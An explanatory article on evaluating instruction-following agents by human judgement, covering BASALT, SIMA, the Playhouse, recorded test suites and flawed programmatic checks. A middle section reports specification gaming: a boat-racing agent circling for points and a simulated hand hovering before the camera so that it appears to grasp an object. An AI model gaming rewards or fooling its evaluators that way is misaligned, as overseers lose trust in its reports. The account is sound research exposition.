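# Evaluating instruction-following agents by human judgement when there is no programmed reward

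## Why people judge agents that have no programmed reward

An instruction-following agent receives a request in natural language and carries it out through a sequence of actions, such as key presses in a video game, clicks on a computer desktop or movements of a robot arm. Anyone who builds or compares such agents needs to know how often they do what people ask. Sometimes a short program can check this, but for many requests nobody knows how to write one, so people watch what the agent did and judge whether it did what was asked.

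One such request is "Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village." It comes from MineRL, a collection of AI research environments set in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The agent starts in a village with stacks of logs, sandstone, glass panes and other materials, and has 14,400 steps, or twelve minutes of play, to finish.

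A programmer who wanted to score the result would have to turn each phrase into a test. A test for style could look for local materials, since desert and plains villages use different ones, but a heap of sandstone in a desert would pass it. Comparing the building with the game's own village houses does not work either. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instructions given to the task's human demonstrators. Under these instructions, demonstrators did not need to copy an existing house, and the organisers preferred slight deviations within the same style. The ban on damage also has exceptions. Demonstrators could reshape the ground to make room and break blocks they had misplaced, but they could not damage existing houses or farms, take animals from pens or attack villagers. A simple count of broken blocks would not separate permitted from forbidden digging.

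Cruder measures do carry some information. Milani and colleagues used clicks of the right mouse button as a stand-in for blocks placed, and found around 180 clicks per episode in house-building. An agent that never clicks has not built a house. But they warn against training agents towards such numbers, because such numbers are easy to exploit. An agent that placed 180 blocks in a row along the path would score as well as one that used them to build a house.

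Milani and colleagues call a task reward-free when it has a description in words but no program that scores success. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its trajectory is the record of its observations and actions. A rater is a person who judges the agent's behaviour. The success rate is the share of episodes judged successful, so it depends on who or what judges them as well as on the agent.

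### The four BASALT tasks

The house is one of four tasks in the BASALT competition, which Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed as a test for agents that learn from people instead of from a reward function. The organisers chose tasks that they expected to be hard to score in code:

- **FindCave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave and end the episode inside it. Digging down from the surface is against the rules.
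- **MakeWaterfall.** The agent starts in steep hills with water, makes a waterfall and takes a "picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the last view the agent chooses serves as the photograph. Raters consider both whether there is a waterfall and how good the picture looks.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen.** The agent fences a pen beside a village house and lures in at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village.
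- **BuildVillageHouse.** The agent builds the house described above and then gives a short tour, turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof come into view.

That tour helps raters, who can assess only what the recording shows. The tasks also differ in how much they depend on taste. Most people will agree on whether an agent is standing in a cave, but they may disagree more about whether a waterfall is "beautiful". House-building was the hardest task for the agents. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that all the entries in the first competition received roughly similar scores on it.

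### Three ways of deciding success

Some requests are more precise than these. Google DeepMind's SIMA project trains agents to follow instructions in many 3D worlds, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The instructions range from "jump" to requests that need detailed knowledge of a game. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) uses three methods to decide whether an agent has succeeded, depending on the world and the request.

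In simulations built for research, code can check whether an agent succeeded by reading the ground-truth state, the simulator's own record of where everything is. For "lift the green cube", it can look up the cube's position. This check is fast, gives the same answer every time and can be strict. In many SIMA tasks, for example, the episode fails as soon as the agent interacts with the wrong object. But code can only check what it can read from such a record. Commercial games generally do not expose their internal state, and no variable in any of these worlds records whether an agent has followed an instruction such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

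For some commercial games, code can read the screen instead. No Man's Sky, for example, displays a message when a player mines carbon, and text-recognition software can detect it. These checks take manual work to write but few resources to run. They can detect only what the game displays as text, and some games display little. They can also be triggered by accident, so *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, requires the text in some tasks to stay visible for several seconds. Programmatic checks, as these and checks on state are called, use code to decide success from the state of the environment, a file or on-screen text.

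Human raters judge everything else by watching a video of the episode. Abi Raad and colleagues describe this as their most general method, but also the slowest and most expensive. Their raters had played the game they were judging for at least 16 hours. They were told to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. A detector that checks for the final message would miss the irrelevant behaviour.

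### How high is a lift?

Work in the Playhouse suggests that people are needed to judge more than vague or artistic requests. The Playhouse is a simulated home that DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team introduced in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). It has several adjoining rooms, with furniture, household objects and toys whose arrangement varies at random. Two participants control virtual robots. The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver carries them out or answers. The setter usually starts from a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you something", looks around and improvises a request that fits the rooms. People played both roles to produce training data. In evaluation, a person is the setter and the agent is the solver.

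One of the simplest requests in this house is to lift an object. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) explains that to score this in code, a programmer must state exactly how high the object has to rise and how much that height depends on the object. A threshold that suits a cup may not suit a chair. People who ask an agent to lift something have no exact height in mind, but they can usually tell whether the agent has lifted it.

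It can also be unclear which object an instruction refers to. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes an episode from the Playroom, the predecessor of the Playhouse. A setter looking at a red toy aeroplane typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table. The researchers counted the episode as a success because the keyboard fitted the words, but a check written for the aeroplane would have counted it as a failure.

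### How often programmatic checks go wrong

Several audits from 2026 indicate how much this matters in benchmarks that researchers use to rank agents. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions for 142 simulated robot tasks with the code that scores them and found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 cases the code accepted an attempt that did not fulfil the instruction, and in 21 it rejected one that did. One task is to shake a bottle, but the code returns success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table. Another is to pick up two bottles, but the code also requires them to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction does not mention.

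The audit looked for situations likely to expose mistakes, so these 61 cases are not an error rate. When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same episodes, up to 9.1% of one agent's verdicts changed. They count a verdict as correct if it matches what a person would conclude from the instruction and the scene, although the reviewer in the audit was a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

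Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, compared human judgements with the built-in checks of RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and found that the two agreed on only 69.09% of episodes. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that 17 of 18 defects in the same benchmark let incomplete attempts pass. Other benchmarks tend to be too strict. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of 413 failed episodes of one strong agent, in which 79 failures came from a criterion that the instruction did not state and another 19 from a check that contradicted it.

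Computer tasks have similar problems. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 episodes that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 (15.3%) were wrongly scored. The agent had completed the task in 16 of these, and the task itself was broken in the other seven. In a desktop task described in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the agent had to rename a photograph of Mount Hua after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which the script marked as a failure because its list of acceptable names included "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not that one.

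Programmatic checks are still useful for some tasks. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdict among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose checks look up particular fields in business records. When success depends on a fact that the software stores, checking it with code is probably better than human judgement because code is cheap and consistent. Code becomes unreliable when the wording of a request allows several outcomes and the programmer has thought of only one.

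### When a flawed score becomes a goal

A flawed check does more harm when an agent trains on it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions and learns to repeat those that bring a high reward, a number that a program computes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

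Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They say more capable learning algorithms make the problem worse, because a better optimiser can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. They also note that judging whether an outcome has occurred is often easier than specifying it in advance. Anyone watching the boat, for example, could see that it was not racing. This is the main argument for using human judges, but people can judge only what they can see. The same article mentions a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

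### Missing in training, missing in evaluation

Without a programmed reward, an agent needs another signal to learn from during training, and researchers need another way to tell whether the trained agent succeeds. Human demonstrations can provide the training signal without providing a way to measure success.

The Playhouse agent of 2021 illustrates this. The team considered it infeasible to program rewards there, because the range of possible interactions was too vast and the criteria for satisfaction were often ambiguous or subjective. Rewarding a beginner by hand was not practical either. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* had already worked through the arithmetic: if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a rater has to sit through about a thousand before there is a success to reward. The team therefore used behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to predict the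 actions of human demonstrators, on almost three years' worth of recorded play. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{K}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the agent, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the demonstrator's action $a$ at time $t$ in recording $n$, given everything it has observed so far. $B$ is the number of recordings in a batch, and $K$ is the length of the stretch. The loss is low when the agent would probably have done what the person did.

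The loss formula contains no reward and does not measure whether the cup reached the table. It weights every time step equally, although the demonstrator does nothing in most of them, so a single grasp may decide the episode but barely change the average. The Interactive Agents Team found that changes to the agent's design could improve the loss while making its behaviour worse, and that badly overfitted agents sometimes performed better. Abi Raad and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between such prediction scores and performance beyond the most basic skills. An agent trained entirely on demonstrations may therefore still need people to judge its behaviour.

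One stage of SIMA 2's training used reinforcement learning on tasks with a verification function, so the reward in that stage was programmed. Its developers still used human raters for part of the evaluation, on tasks where such a function was hard to write.

### What an evaluation by people has to settle

Researchers who use raters face several choices that affect what the scores mean. One is whether the rater interacts with the agent live or watches a recording. In the Playhouse, live judgement is closest to the agent's purpose of working with people, but each person makes up their own requests, so two agents never get exactly the same test. Recordings let different people judge the same episode, but the raters can't respond to the agent or try something else.

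Raters can judge an agent on its own or against another agent. SIMA's raters say whether the agent succeeded, which gives a success rate that is meaningful without a comparison. BASALT's raters watch two agents attempt the same task and pick the better one, and a rating system called TrueSkill turns their choices into a ranking. The ranking can separate two agents even when both fail at a task such as building a house, but it does not show whether the better agent performs well.

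Raters also differ in what they know. For the second BASALT competition, Milani and colleagues hired 65 crowd workers who had passed a short test of basic Minecraft knowledge, whereas the SIMA project relied on experienced players of each game. Evaluators must also decide how many people judge each episode. SIMA 2's developers collected five independent ratings per video because raters do not always agree. In the same working hours, raters could have judged five times as many videos once each.

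## Judging an agent during live interaction

In interactive evaluation, the person who judges the agent also gives it instructions live. The two share an environment and can react to each other. DeepMind tested its agents this way in the Playroom and later in the Playhouse.

At the start of a Playroom session, a person acting as setter, usually a contractor paid by the hour, entered a randomly furnished room. One of 24 basic prompts appeared on the screen, sometimes with an extra request to refer to objects by colour or to use words like "near" and "behind". The setter improvised an instruction, typed it into a chat box, watched the agent and pressed a key to end the episode once the agent had done what was asked or clearly would not. Otherwise, the episode ended after two minutes. When two people played the game, the setter took 26 seconds on average to pose a task, almost as long as the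 28 seconds the solver took to complete it.

The last step is to judge whether the interaction succeeded, and the two projects did this differently. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, raters later watched a recording of the session and marked it as successful or unsuccessful. The setter's decision to stop did not count as a score. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the setters themselves reported whether the interaction had succeeded.

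This choice matters when an instruction is ambiguous, because the setter knows what they meant, while a later rater has only the words. In the keyboard and toy aeroplane example, a setter who wanted the aeroplane might have called the episode a failure. But a rater with a recording can replay it to check details the setter missed.

### How well agents and people did

The Playroom team collected 27,895 live episodes with four agents. Raters judged the best agent successful in 59.01% of its episodes, with similar results for instructions to do something (60.10%) and for questions (57.25%). When a person took the agent's place, the success rate was above 90%.

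The same agent scored slightly lower, 57.02%, when the researchers replaced the live setter with a recording of one. A recorded setter moves along a fixed path and may knock over something the agent needs. The researchers suggest that a live setter may have helped by keeping out of the agent's way. If so, a small part of the live score is due to the setter's behaviour. The test with recordings also left out two kinds of request that need a responsive partner, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the gap.

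In the Playhouse, episodes lasted five minutes and usually contained several instructions. The agent succeeded in over 70% of interactions, which was 75% of the human level according to the results section. This implies that people in the same role succeeded about 93% of the time. The paper's abstract instead gives the agent's success rate as 75%. The team also used live sessions to compare versions of the agent. Removing its vision, its language input or other components lowered the success rate, while more training data and larger models raised it.

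The rise from 59% to over 70% cannot be attributed entirely to better agents, because the rooms, the length of the episodes and the source of the verdict all changed. Both figures also come from interactions with cooperative users. The Playhouse setters did not look for weaknesses or try to provoke bad behaviour, so a user who did would probably see more failures.

### Why live judgement became the standard

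DeepMind's researchers called live interaction the "gold standard" in both 2020 and 2022, and used it to check whether cheaper measures could be trusted.

One advantage of live interaction is that people ask for things a test designer would not think of. While recording demonstrations, one setter told the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool with any object, so that the ball rolled towards the clock. But the participants were paid and were responding to prompts in a game, so they may not have asked for what people would want from a robot at home.

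A live partner can also respond to the agent. The Playhouse agent sometimes asked clarifying questions, which only a live setter could answer. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes a cheaper test in which the agent takes over partway through a recording of two people. From that point the setter stands still and says nothing, so the agent cannot hand over an object or hold a conversation. If researchers tested each turn of a conversation separately, every turn would start from what the human solver had said and done, and the agent might never have reached that point by itself. A live session also tests timing, because the agent has to act while the other person is moving and waiting.

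The scoring rules determine how much of the live interaction affects the result. In the Playroom, raters saw at most 60 seconds of each episode, and the clip stopped five seconds after the agent first spoke. The agent's first answer had to be correct, so the episode counted as a failure even if the agent corrected itself after the setter objected. To measure how well an agent recovers from mistakes, researchers need both live sessions and a verdict on the whole exchange.

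### When the score depends on the person

By 2022, the Playhouse team was testing each agent in an average of about 2,200 live episodes, each with around 3.5 instructions. Even with this much data, the team found the scores hard to interpret.

Different people gave different scores because they made different requests and probably also because they had different standards for success. When the same person sets the task and judges the result, researchers cannot easily separate these two causes. They can isolate the difference in standards by asking new people to judge the same behaviour. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that carry out tasks on the web. Users had submitted a task, watched two agents attempt it and voted for the better one or for a tie. New people then judged 25 of these comparisons, and their majority vote matched the original user's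 vote in 63.2% of cases. When the researchers removed ties and forced a choice between the two agents, the match rose to 100%. In this small sample, people agreed on which agent was better but not on whether the difference was large enough to matter.

Scores also varied between sessions with the same person. The Playhouse team noted that people may change what they ask for over time. If researchers test one agent in March and its successor in June, a change in the setters' habits can look like a change in the agent. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing both agents in the same sessions, in random order and without telling the setters which is which.

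Researchers also have little control over the instructions. The score can swing from one batch of sessions to the next if setters ask for very different things, and it covers only a few skills if they keep returning to a few favourite requests. Prompts help, but they specify only the type of request. "Lift the duck" and "lift the thing behind the chair that isn't red" both fit the same prompt, but the second is much harder.

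### Easier requests for weaker agents

The most serious problem is that the difficulty of the instructions can depend on the agent. The Playhouse team noticed that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. For example, someone who has just watched an agent fail to find a duck may not ask it to arrange five objects in a row. Hiding the agent's name does not prevent this, because the person giving instructions can still see how well it performs. With three or four instructions in an episode, they can adjust within minutes.

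The team did not report how large this shift was, but an invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose all requests are either easy or hard, and agent A is better than agent B at both. Setters give A equal numbers of easy and hard requests, but they soon notice that B struggles and make 80% of its requests easy.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 90% | 80% |
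| Success on hard requests | 50% | 30% |
| Share of requests that are easy | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate in live sessions | 70% | 70% |
| Success rate if half the requests were easy | 70% | 55% |

Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 80% and 30%. If human setters make half of A's requests easy but 80% of B's, both agents score 70% in live interaction (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 for A, and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 for B). B would score 15 points lower on the same mix of requests as A. If setters made 90% of B's requests easy, B would score 75% and appear to be the better agent.

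More generally, let $p_{A,d}$ be agent A's success rate on requests of difficulty $d$, and let $w_{A,d}$ be the share of its requests that have this difficulty. The difference between the two live scores $S_A$ and $S_B$ is then

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_d w_{A,d}\,(p_{A,d}-p_{B,d}) \;+\; \sum_d (w_{A,d}-w_{B,d})\,p_{B,d}$$

The first sum compares the agents on the same mix of requests and is +15 points. The second comes entirely from the setters' choices and is −15 points. The live scores give only the total, which is zero.

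Collecting more episodes does not solve this problem. An agent tested in 2,200 episodes, with an average of 3.5 instructions each, receives about 7,700 instructions. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of a 70% success rate would be only about half a percentage point, but the rate would still be misleading.

Evaluators could correct for differences in instruction difficulty between agents by asking someone to rate each instruction without seeing the agent's attempt, then calculating what each agent would have scored on the same mix. This works only if the ratings capture most of what makes an instruction difficult and the weaker agent also received enough hard instructions, which setters may have stopped giving it. It is simpler to give every agent the same instructions, as the Playhouse team did in its test with recordings.

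### Agents too slow for a live test

A live session is possible only if the agent can keep up with the person. The Playhouse team wanted its agents to run at 30 steps per second, but many ran at about half that speed. Its largest agent had 165 million parameters, about three times as many as the original Playhouse agent, and was too big to test live.

It was also the team's best agent in the test with recordings. Larger agents generally did better in both kinds of test, so relying on live sessions alone would have excluded the most promising design. The team preferred to find out how good a large agent could be before working on its speed. This size limit depends on the available hardware and software, and 165 million parameters is small by current standards. But any agent too slow for its setting will face the same problem.

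Speed matters less for many web and desktop tasks, where the screen usually stays the same until the next click. A user can submit a task and judge the result when the agent has finished.

### Users who bring their own tasks

Recent platforms for web and computer-use agents collect tasks from users but control how the agents receive them. On BrowserArena, a user types in a task before the platform randomly chooses two language models to carry it out, so the user cannot make the task easier for a weak agent. Both agents get the same wording and work on the live web. The user then sees their answers and an animation of their steps, and votes.

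Anupam and colleagues also restricted what users could ask. They recruited people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and asked for tasks that involve clicking and interacting with websites, not questions that a chatbot or a page of search results could answer. This kept the test focused on web navigation but removed many requests that people would make in ordinary use. After outages, logging problems and invalid responses, 109 tasks from 98 people remained. Most people contributed only one task, so they had little chance to adapt to the agents.

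The users also marked individual steps as correct or incorrect and explained what had gone wrong. Their comments repeatedly mentioned problems with captchas, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. The researchers then built sets of tasks around each problem to compare the models under more controlled conditions. This seems a good use of live judgement because users can reveal problems that researchers did not expect, and a fixed test can then measure how common those problems are in each agent.

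Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, propose stricter controls for agents that operate a whole desktop. They run the platform, and their paper describes its design but reports no results from real users. Two agents work on a user's task at the same time, on identical virtual desktops with the same files and time limits. Nothing the user submits affects which agents the platform chooses. Judges watch replays without knowing the agents' names and can choose one agent, declare a tie, reject both or abstain. The platform excludes a comparison if the text reveals a model's name or if the user stopped one of the agents early.

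A vote from the user who submitted the task counts only if nobody else has judged the comparison. This limits the influence of any one person's standards, but it also means the platform can discard the opinion of the one person who knows what the request meant. Kovuru and Jannu expect that many comparisons on a young platform will have no other judge, and they propose publishing how many do.

Giving both agents the same task prevents easy requests from favouring one of them within a comparison, but the choice of tasks can still affect the ranking. If users become cautious and ask only for simple things, both agents will often succeed and the votes will provide little evidence of which is better. Kovuru and Jannu acknowledge that they do not correct for who uses the platform or what those people ask. A ranking based on one group's tasks may not hold for people with different work.

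These platforms also lack much of what made live sessions attractive in the Playhouse, because users write one request and judge the finished attempts, without answering the agent's questions or correcting it along the way. Allowing a conversation would make the comparison harder to control, because the user's second message would depend on what each agent did after the first.

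## Judging recorded behaviour as success or failure

Researchers can give every agent the same test by recording the agents first and asking human raters to judge the recordings later. The raters then can't influence what the agents have to do.

The Playroom team used a simple version of this method in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. It took recordings of two people playing together that it had not used in training, recreated the room and put an agent in the solver's place. It then replayed the setter's typed words and movements while the agent acted. Raters watched the agent's episode in a viewer where they could skip forwards and backwards. They marked the episode as successful or unsuccessful and, if it was successful, marked when success first occurred. The team collected around 10,000 judged episodes for each agent.

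The two kinds of request that the team left out were handing over an object and doing two things in a row. On the rest, raters could clearly tell apart agents with different training:

| Agent | Judged successful as solver |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human players, without vision | 2.3% |
| Imitation of human players | 20.1% |
| The same, with extra training to connect words and images | 37.3% |
| The same, with practice on instructions from another agent | 46.8% |
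| The same, with practice on recorded human instructions as well | 57.0% |

When people tested four agents live, the agents ranked in the same order as they did when judged on recordings, with similar success rates. This was early evidence that recordings could replace many live sessions.

### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind's researchers developed the method into a fixed test for the Playhouse, the Standardised Test Suite, described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. Each of its 160 scenarios comes from a recording of two people. The researchers searched a month of recordings not used for training and chose ten scenarios for each of 16 kinds of request, such as lifting something, arranging objects or answering a yes/no question.

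Some of these categories matched the prompts that setters had received, so the researchers could filter the recordings by prompt. For the others, they had to search by hand. They used intuition to include a range of difficulty in each category, considering the wording of the instruction, the objects and the layout of the room. They also included easy scenarios, because a suite of only hard ones could not distinguish between weak agents.

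The researchers also considered starting from the data, for example by collecting live interactions in which agents had failed. This is quicker, and the scenarios resemble what people ask for, but researchers can sort them only by what the recordings contain. Choosing categories first makes the results easier to interpret, but the score may agree less with live judgement if people rarely make those requests. The first version of the suite combined the two approaches.

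Each scenario starts with a context period, in which the recording plays. The agent receives what the human solver saw, and the system forces its actions to match the human's, so every agent has the same history. At a fixed point, the agent takes over for a set length of time. This handover might come when the setter gives the instruction or when the solver approaches the shelf. A late handover tests fewer skills, because the human has already done part of the work.

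In one scenario, the setter types "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". In a successful continuation, the agent picks up the pillow and touches the correct candle with it, while in an unsuccessful one, it picks up the yellow candle and touches a cushion. The second agent seems to have recognised some of the words but not how they fit together. A rater still marks this as a failure, although it is much closer to the request than standing still.

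The system generates ten continuations of each scenario, or 1,600 per agent. They differ mainly because the agent samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned. Raters watch each continuation and place one marker at the first success or failure, whichever comes first, so an agent that fails and then corrects itself gets no credit for the correction. Judging recordings takes raters less time than a live session, in which they also have to think of an instruction and wait for the agent.

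The agent's score is its success rate over all continuations. If $y_{s,k}$ is 1 when continuation $k$ of scenario $s$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{s=1}^{160}\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} y_{s,k}\right)$$

Every agent faces the same scenarios, so a weak agent cannot benefit from easier requests as it can in live sessions. But the researchers decide the mix of requests, and each category contributes one sixteenth of the score, however often people would make that kind of request. Generating more continuations reduces the effect of luck, but the score still depends on only 160 scenarios.

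The part of the formula in brackets is the agent's success rate on a single scenario. The researchers used it to measure how consistent an agent is and how hard a scenario is. If strong agents succeed in only two of ten attempts, for example, the scenario is probably difficult. The position of the success marker also shows how long the agent took, which can distinguish two agents with the same success rate.

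### How well each measure tracked live judgement

The Playhouse team compared the suite with two automatic measures. One was the log probability of human actions in recordings, which behavioural cloning maximises. The other was a set of scripted tasks, in which code gives the instruction and checks the result. The researchers ranked their agents by each measure and compared the rankings with the one from live sessions.

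They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the agents. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s positions in two rankings of $n$ agents, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The results were:

| Measure | Correlation with live judgement |
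|---|---|
| Log probability of human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

The suite had the highest correlation, but the comparison involved only about 19 agents, an estimate based on the p-values reported for the first two measures (0.045 and 0.003). For 19 agents, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.55 to 0.93 for the suite's correlation and 0.25 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks' correlation. The suite is probably the better guide, but its advantage could be much smaller or larger than it appears in the table.

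The choice of agents also affects these figures. Some agents had no vision or were trained on a sixteenth of the data, and these would rank near the bottom on almost any sensible measure. A correlation across such a varied group is weak evidence that the suite can separate two good agents with similar scores. On the other hand, live scores are noisy, which lowers their correlation with even a perfect measure.

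The researchers note that they could raise the correlation by keeping only the scenarios that best match live judgement. They would then need to test the new suite on other agents, because the selection would partly fit the noise in one set of live scores.

Scripted tasks had seemed more promising in 2020, when the Playroom team found that the results generally agreed with human evaluation. The team used six tasks, three with instructions and three with questions. For "Lift an X", the agent had to raise the right kind of object above one metre without picking up anything else first. For "Put an X near a Y", the two had to come within one metre of each other. People succeeded at the second task only 65% of the time, partly because their idea of when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition.

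By 2022, scripted tasks had become a poor way to evaluate agents above a certain level of competence. They cover few of the things people ask for, and an agent can do well on them without being useful in general. For example, an agent that moves objects well but cannot speak would score highly on a lifting task but fail in most conversations with a person.

### Why log probability misleads

Because log probability counts every time step equally, the many steps in which people do nothing can outweigh the few that matter. Suppose a recording has 500 steps. The player does nothing in 499 of them and grasps a cup in the other. Agent A assigns a probability of 99% to each "do nothing" step but only 1% to the grasp. Agent B assigns 97% to each "do nothing" step and 90% to the grasp. Their average log probabilities are

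$$A:\ \frac{499\ln 0.99+\ln 0.01}{500}\approx -0.019 \qquad B:\ \frac{499\ln 0.97+\ln 0.90}{500}\approx -0.031$$

A has the better score because its average is closer to zero, but B is 90 times as likely as A to grasp the cup when the player did. The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever the recordings are mostly inactivity.

Researchers could give more weight to important actions, but they would first have to know which ones those are. The Playhouse team gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where only the choice at the junction matters. In a furnished house, the important action depends on the instruction, and a grasp that completes one task may ruin another.

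Even if every action mattered equally, log probability would also miss the consequences of the agent's own mistakes, because it measures the agent's predictions only along the path that a person took. When the agent acts by itself, a small mistake can take it somewhere no person went, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the episode's length. A continuation includes the consequences of these mistakes.

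The 2020 results show that log probability can be a misleading measure. Raters judged the two agents that practised on instructions successful in 46.8% and 57.0% of episodes, compared with 20.1% and 37.3% for the two that learned only from recordings. But the agents that practised were worse at predicting human actions, so a researcher who chose among the four by log probability would have rejected the two most successful.

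Log probability is useful early in training because it is available automatically and can reveal an agent that has learned very little. It is less informative for better agents, because many of them score close to the best achievable value.

### Agents that succeed by guessing

A success rate can also mislead when an agent can satisfy the rater without understanding the situation. In the Standardised Test Suite, an agent without vision did reasonably well at answering questions but failed almost completely at following instructions. The researchers think it had learned which answers were common in the training data. Some questions also have few possible answers, so a guess is often correct. But the agent has to find a particular object before it can lift it.

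The scripted tasks in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* show the same pattern in more detail:

| Task | Agent without vision | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an object is in the room | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| Count objects | 28% | 28% | 85% |
| Name an object's colour | 14% | 57% | 73% |
| Go to something | 17% | 69% | 84% |
| Lift an object | 0% | 79% | 93% |
| Put one object near another | 2% | 37% | 65% |

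The best agent gave the correct count 28% of the time, but the agent that could not see the objects did equally well. Zero, one and two were the most common answers, so an agent could sometimes be right by guessing one of them. The result is therefore no evidence that the best agent could count.

Success rates on yes/no questions can be roughly corrected for guessing, because the two answers were about equally common. Suppose an agent knows the answer to a share $q$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right. Its success rate is then $p = q + (1-q)/2$, so $q = 2p-1$. By this calculation, the best agent, with a success rate of 72%, knew 44% of the answers, while people, at 80%, knew 60%, which is a larger relative gap. The Playhouse team left a statistic that penalises guessing to future work, so the suite's overall score still includes lucky answers. The separate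 scores for questions and instructions are therefore more informative than the total.

Instructions are harder to guess, but an agent can sometimes infer them from the scene. Abi Raad and colleagues describe a room with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, where an agent could cut the carrot just because that is the obvious thing to do. They recommend scenes that allow many actions and, ideally, several instructions for the same starting point.

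The SIMA researchers also trained an agent that received no language. On a set of tasks in the game No Man's Sky, raters judged it successful 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the main SIMA agent. The main agent must therefore have used the instructions, but some of its successes may have come from doing what players usually do in that situation. A control like this is probably worth including in any recorded test, because raters cannot tell from a recording why the agent did the right thing.

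### Worlds that researchers cannot reset

The Standardised Test Suite requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly, so that every object at the handover is where it was in the original recording. Replaying the key presses may not be enough, since the Playhouse's physics is not entirely deterministic. The team had to build software to save and restore the state of the world, and this software became harder to maintain as the Playhouse grew more complex.

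The researchers expect restoring a recorded situation to be unworkable outside simulation. A robotics team can put a cup back on a marked spot, but it cannot easily restore a pile of laundry or a person halfway through a gesture. In software, researchers can restore a virtual desktop from a saved copy, but not a live website.

Outsiders could not repeat the test, because DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the rating tools. The researchers offered the method as a design for others to copy.

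### A partner who cannot respond

The Playroom team had let the recorded setter keep moving, but its movements made less sense the further the agent departed from what the original solver did. In the suite, the setter stops acting at the handover, which rules out live conversation.

The researchers suggest two ways around this. One is to test each turn of a conversation separately, though they doubt this is realistic. The other is to let a trained agent play the setter and respond after the handover.

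A simulated setter can make mistakes. In 2020, the Playroom team had its best agent play both setter and solver, and raters judged both sides successful in 39.6% of episodes. When the same agent was the solver and the setters were recorded humans, it succeeded in 57.0%. A simulated partner for the suite would have an easier task, since a person would already have given the first instruction, but its mistakes could still make a good solver appear to fail.

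*HODAgent* (2026) tests software for humanoid robots with a simulated user, which talks with the robot and can interrupt it during a task. Each test case fixes the scene, the goals and their order, the user's persona and what the user may do. A rule-based program checks the physical result, a separate judge assesses the conversation, and the episode counts as a joint success only if it passes both checks. The simulated user restores two-way dialogue without a person in every session, but it also brings back some of the variation of live tests because its replies depend on what each robot does. Fixed rules can limit this variation but cannot remove it, so researchers still need to check whether failures come from the robot or the simulated user.

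### Recorded tests in commercial games

The SIMA researchers had to judge recordings from games they could not fully control. Abi Raad and colleagues found it difficult to return an agent to exactly the same state in a commercial game, and each task took longer to load than in a research environment. They used saved games from expert play instead. A script starts the game, goes through the menus and loads the saved file. The agent then receives a written instruction. It does not have to follow a human recording first, and there is no setter in the game world who could interfere with it.

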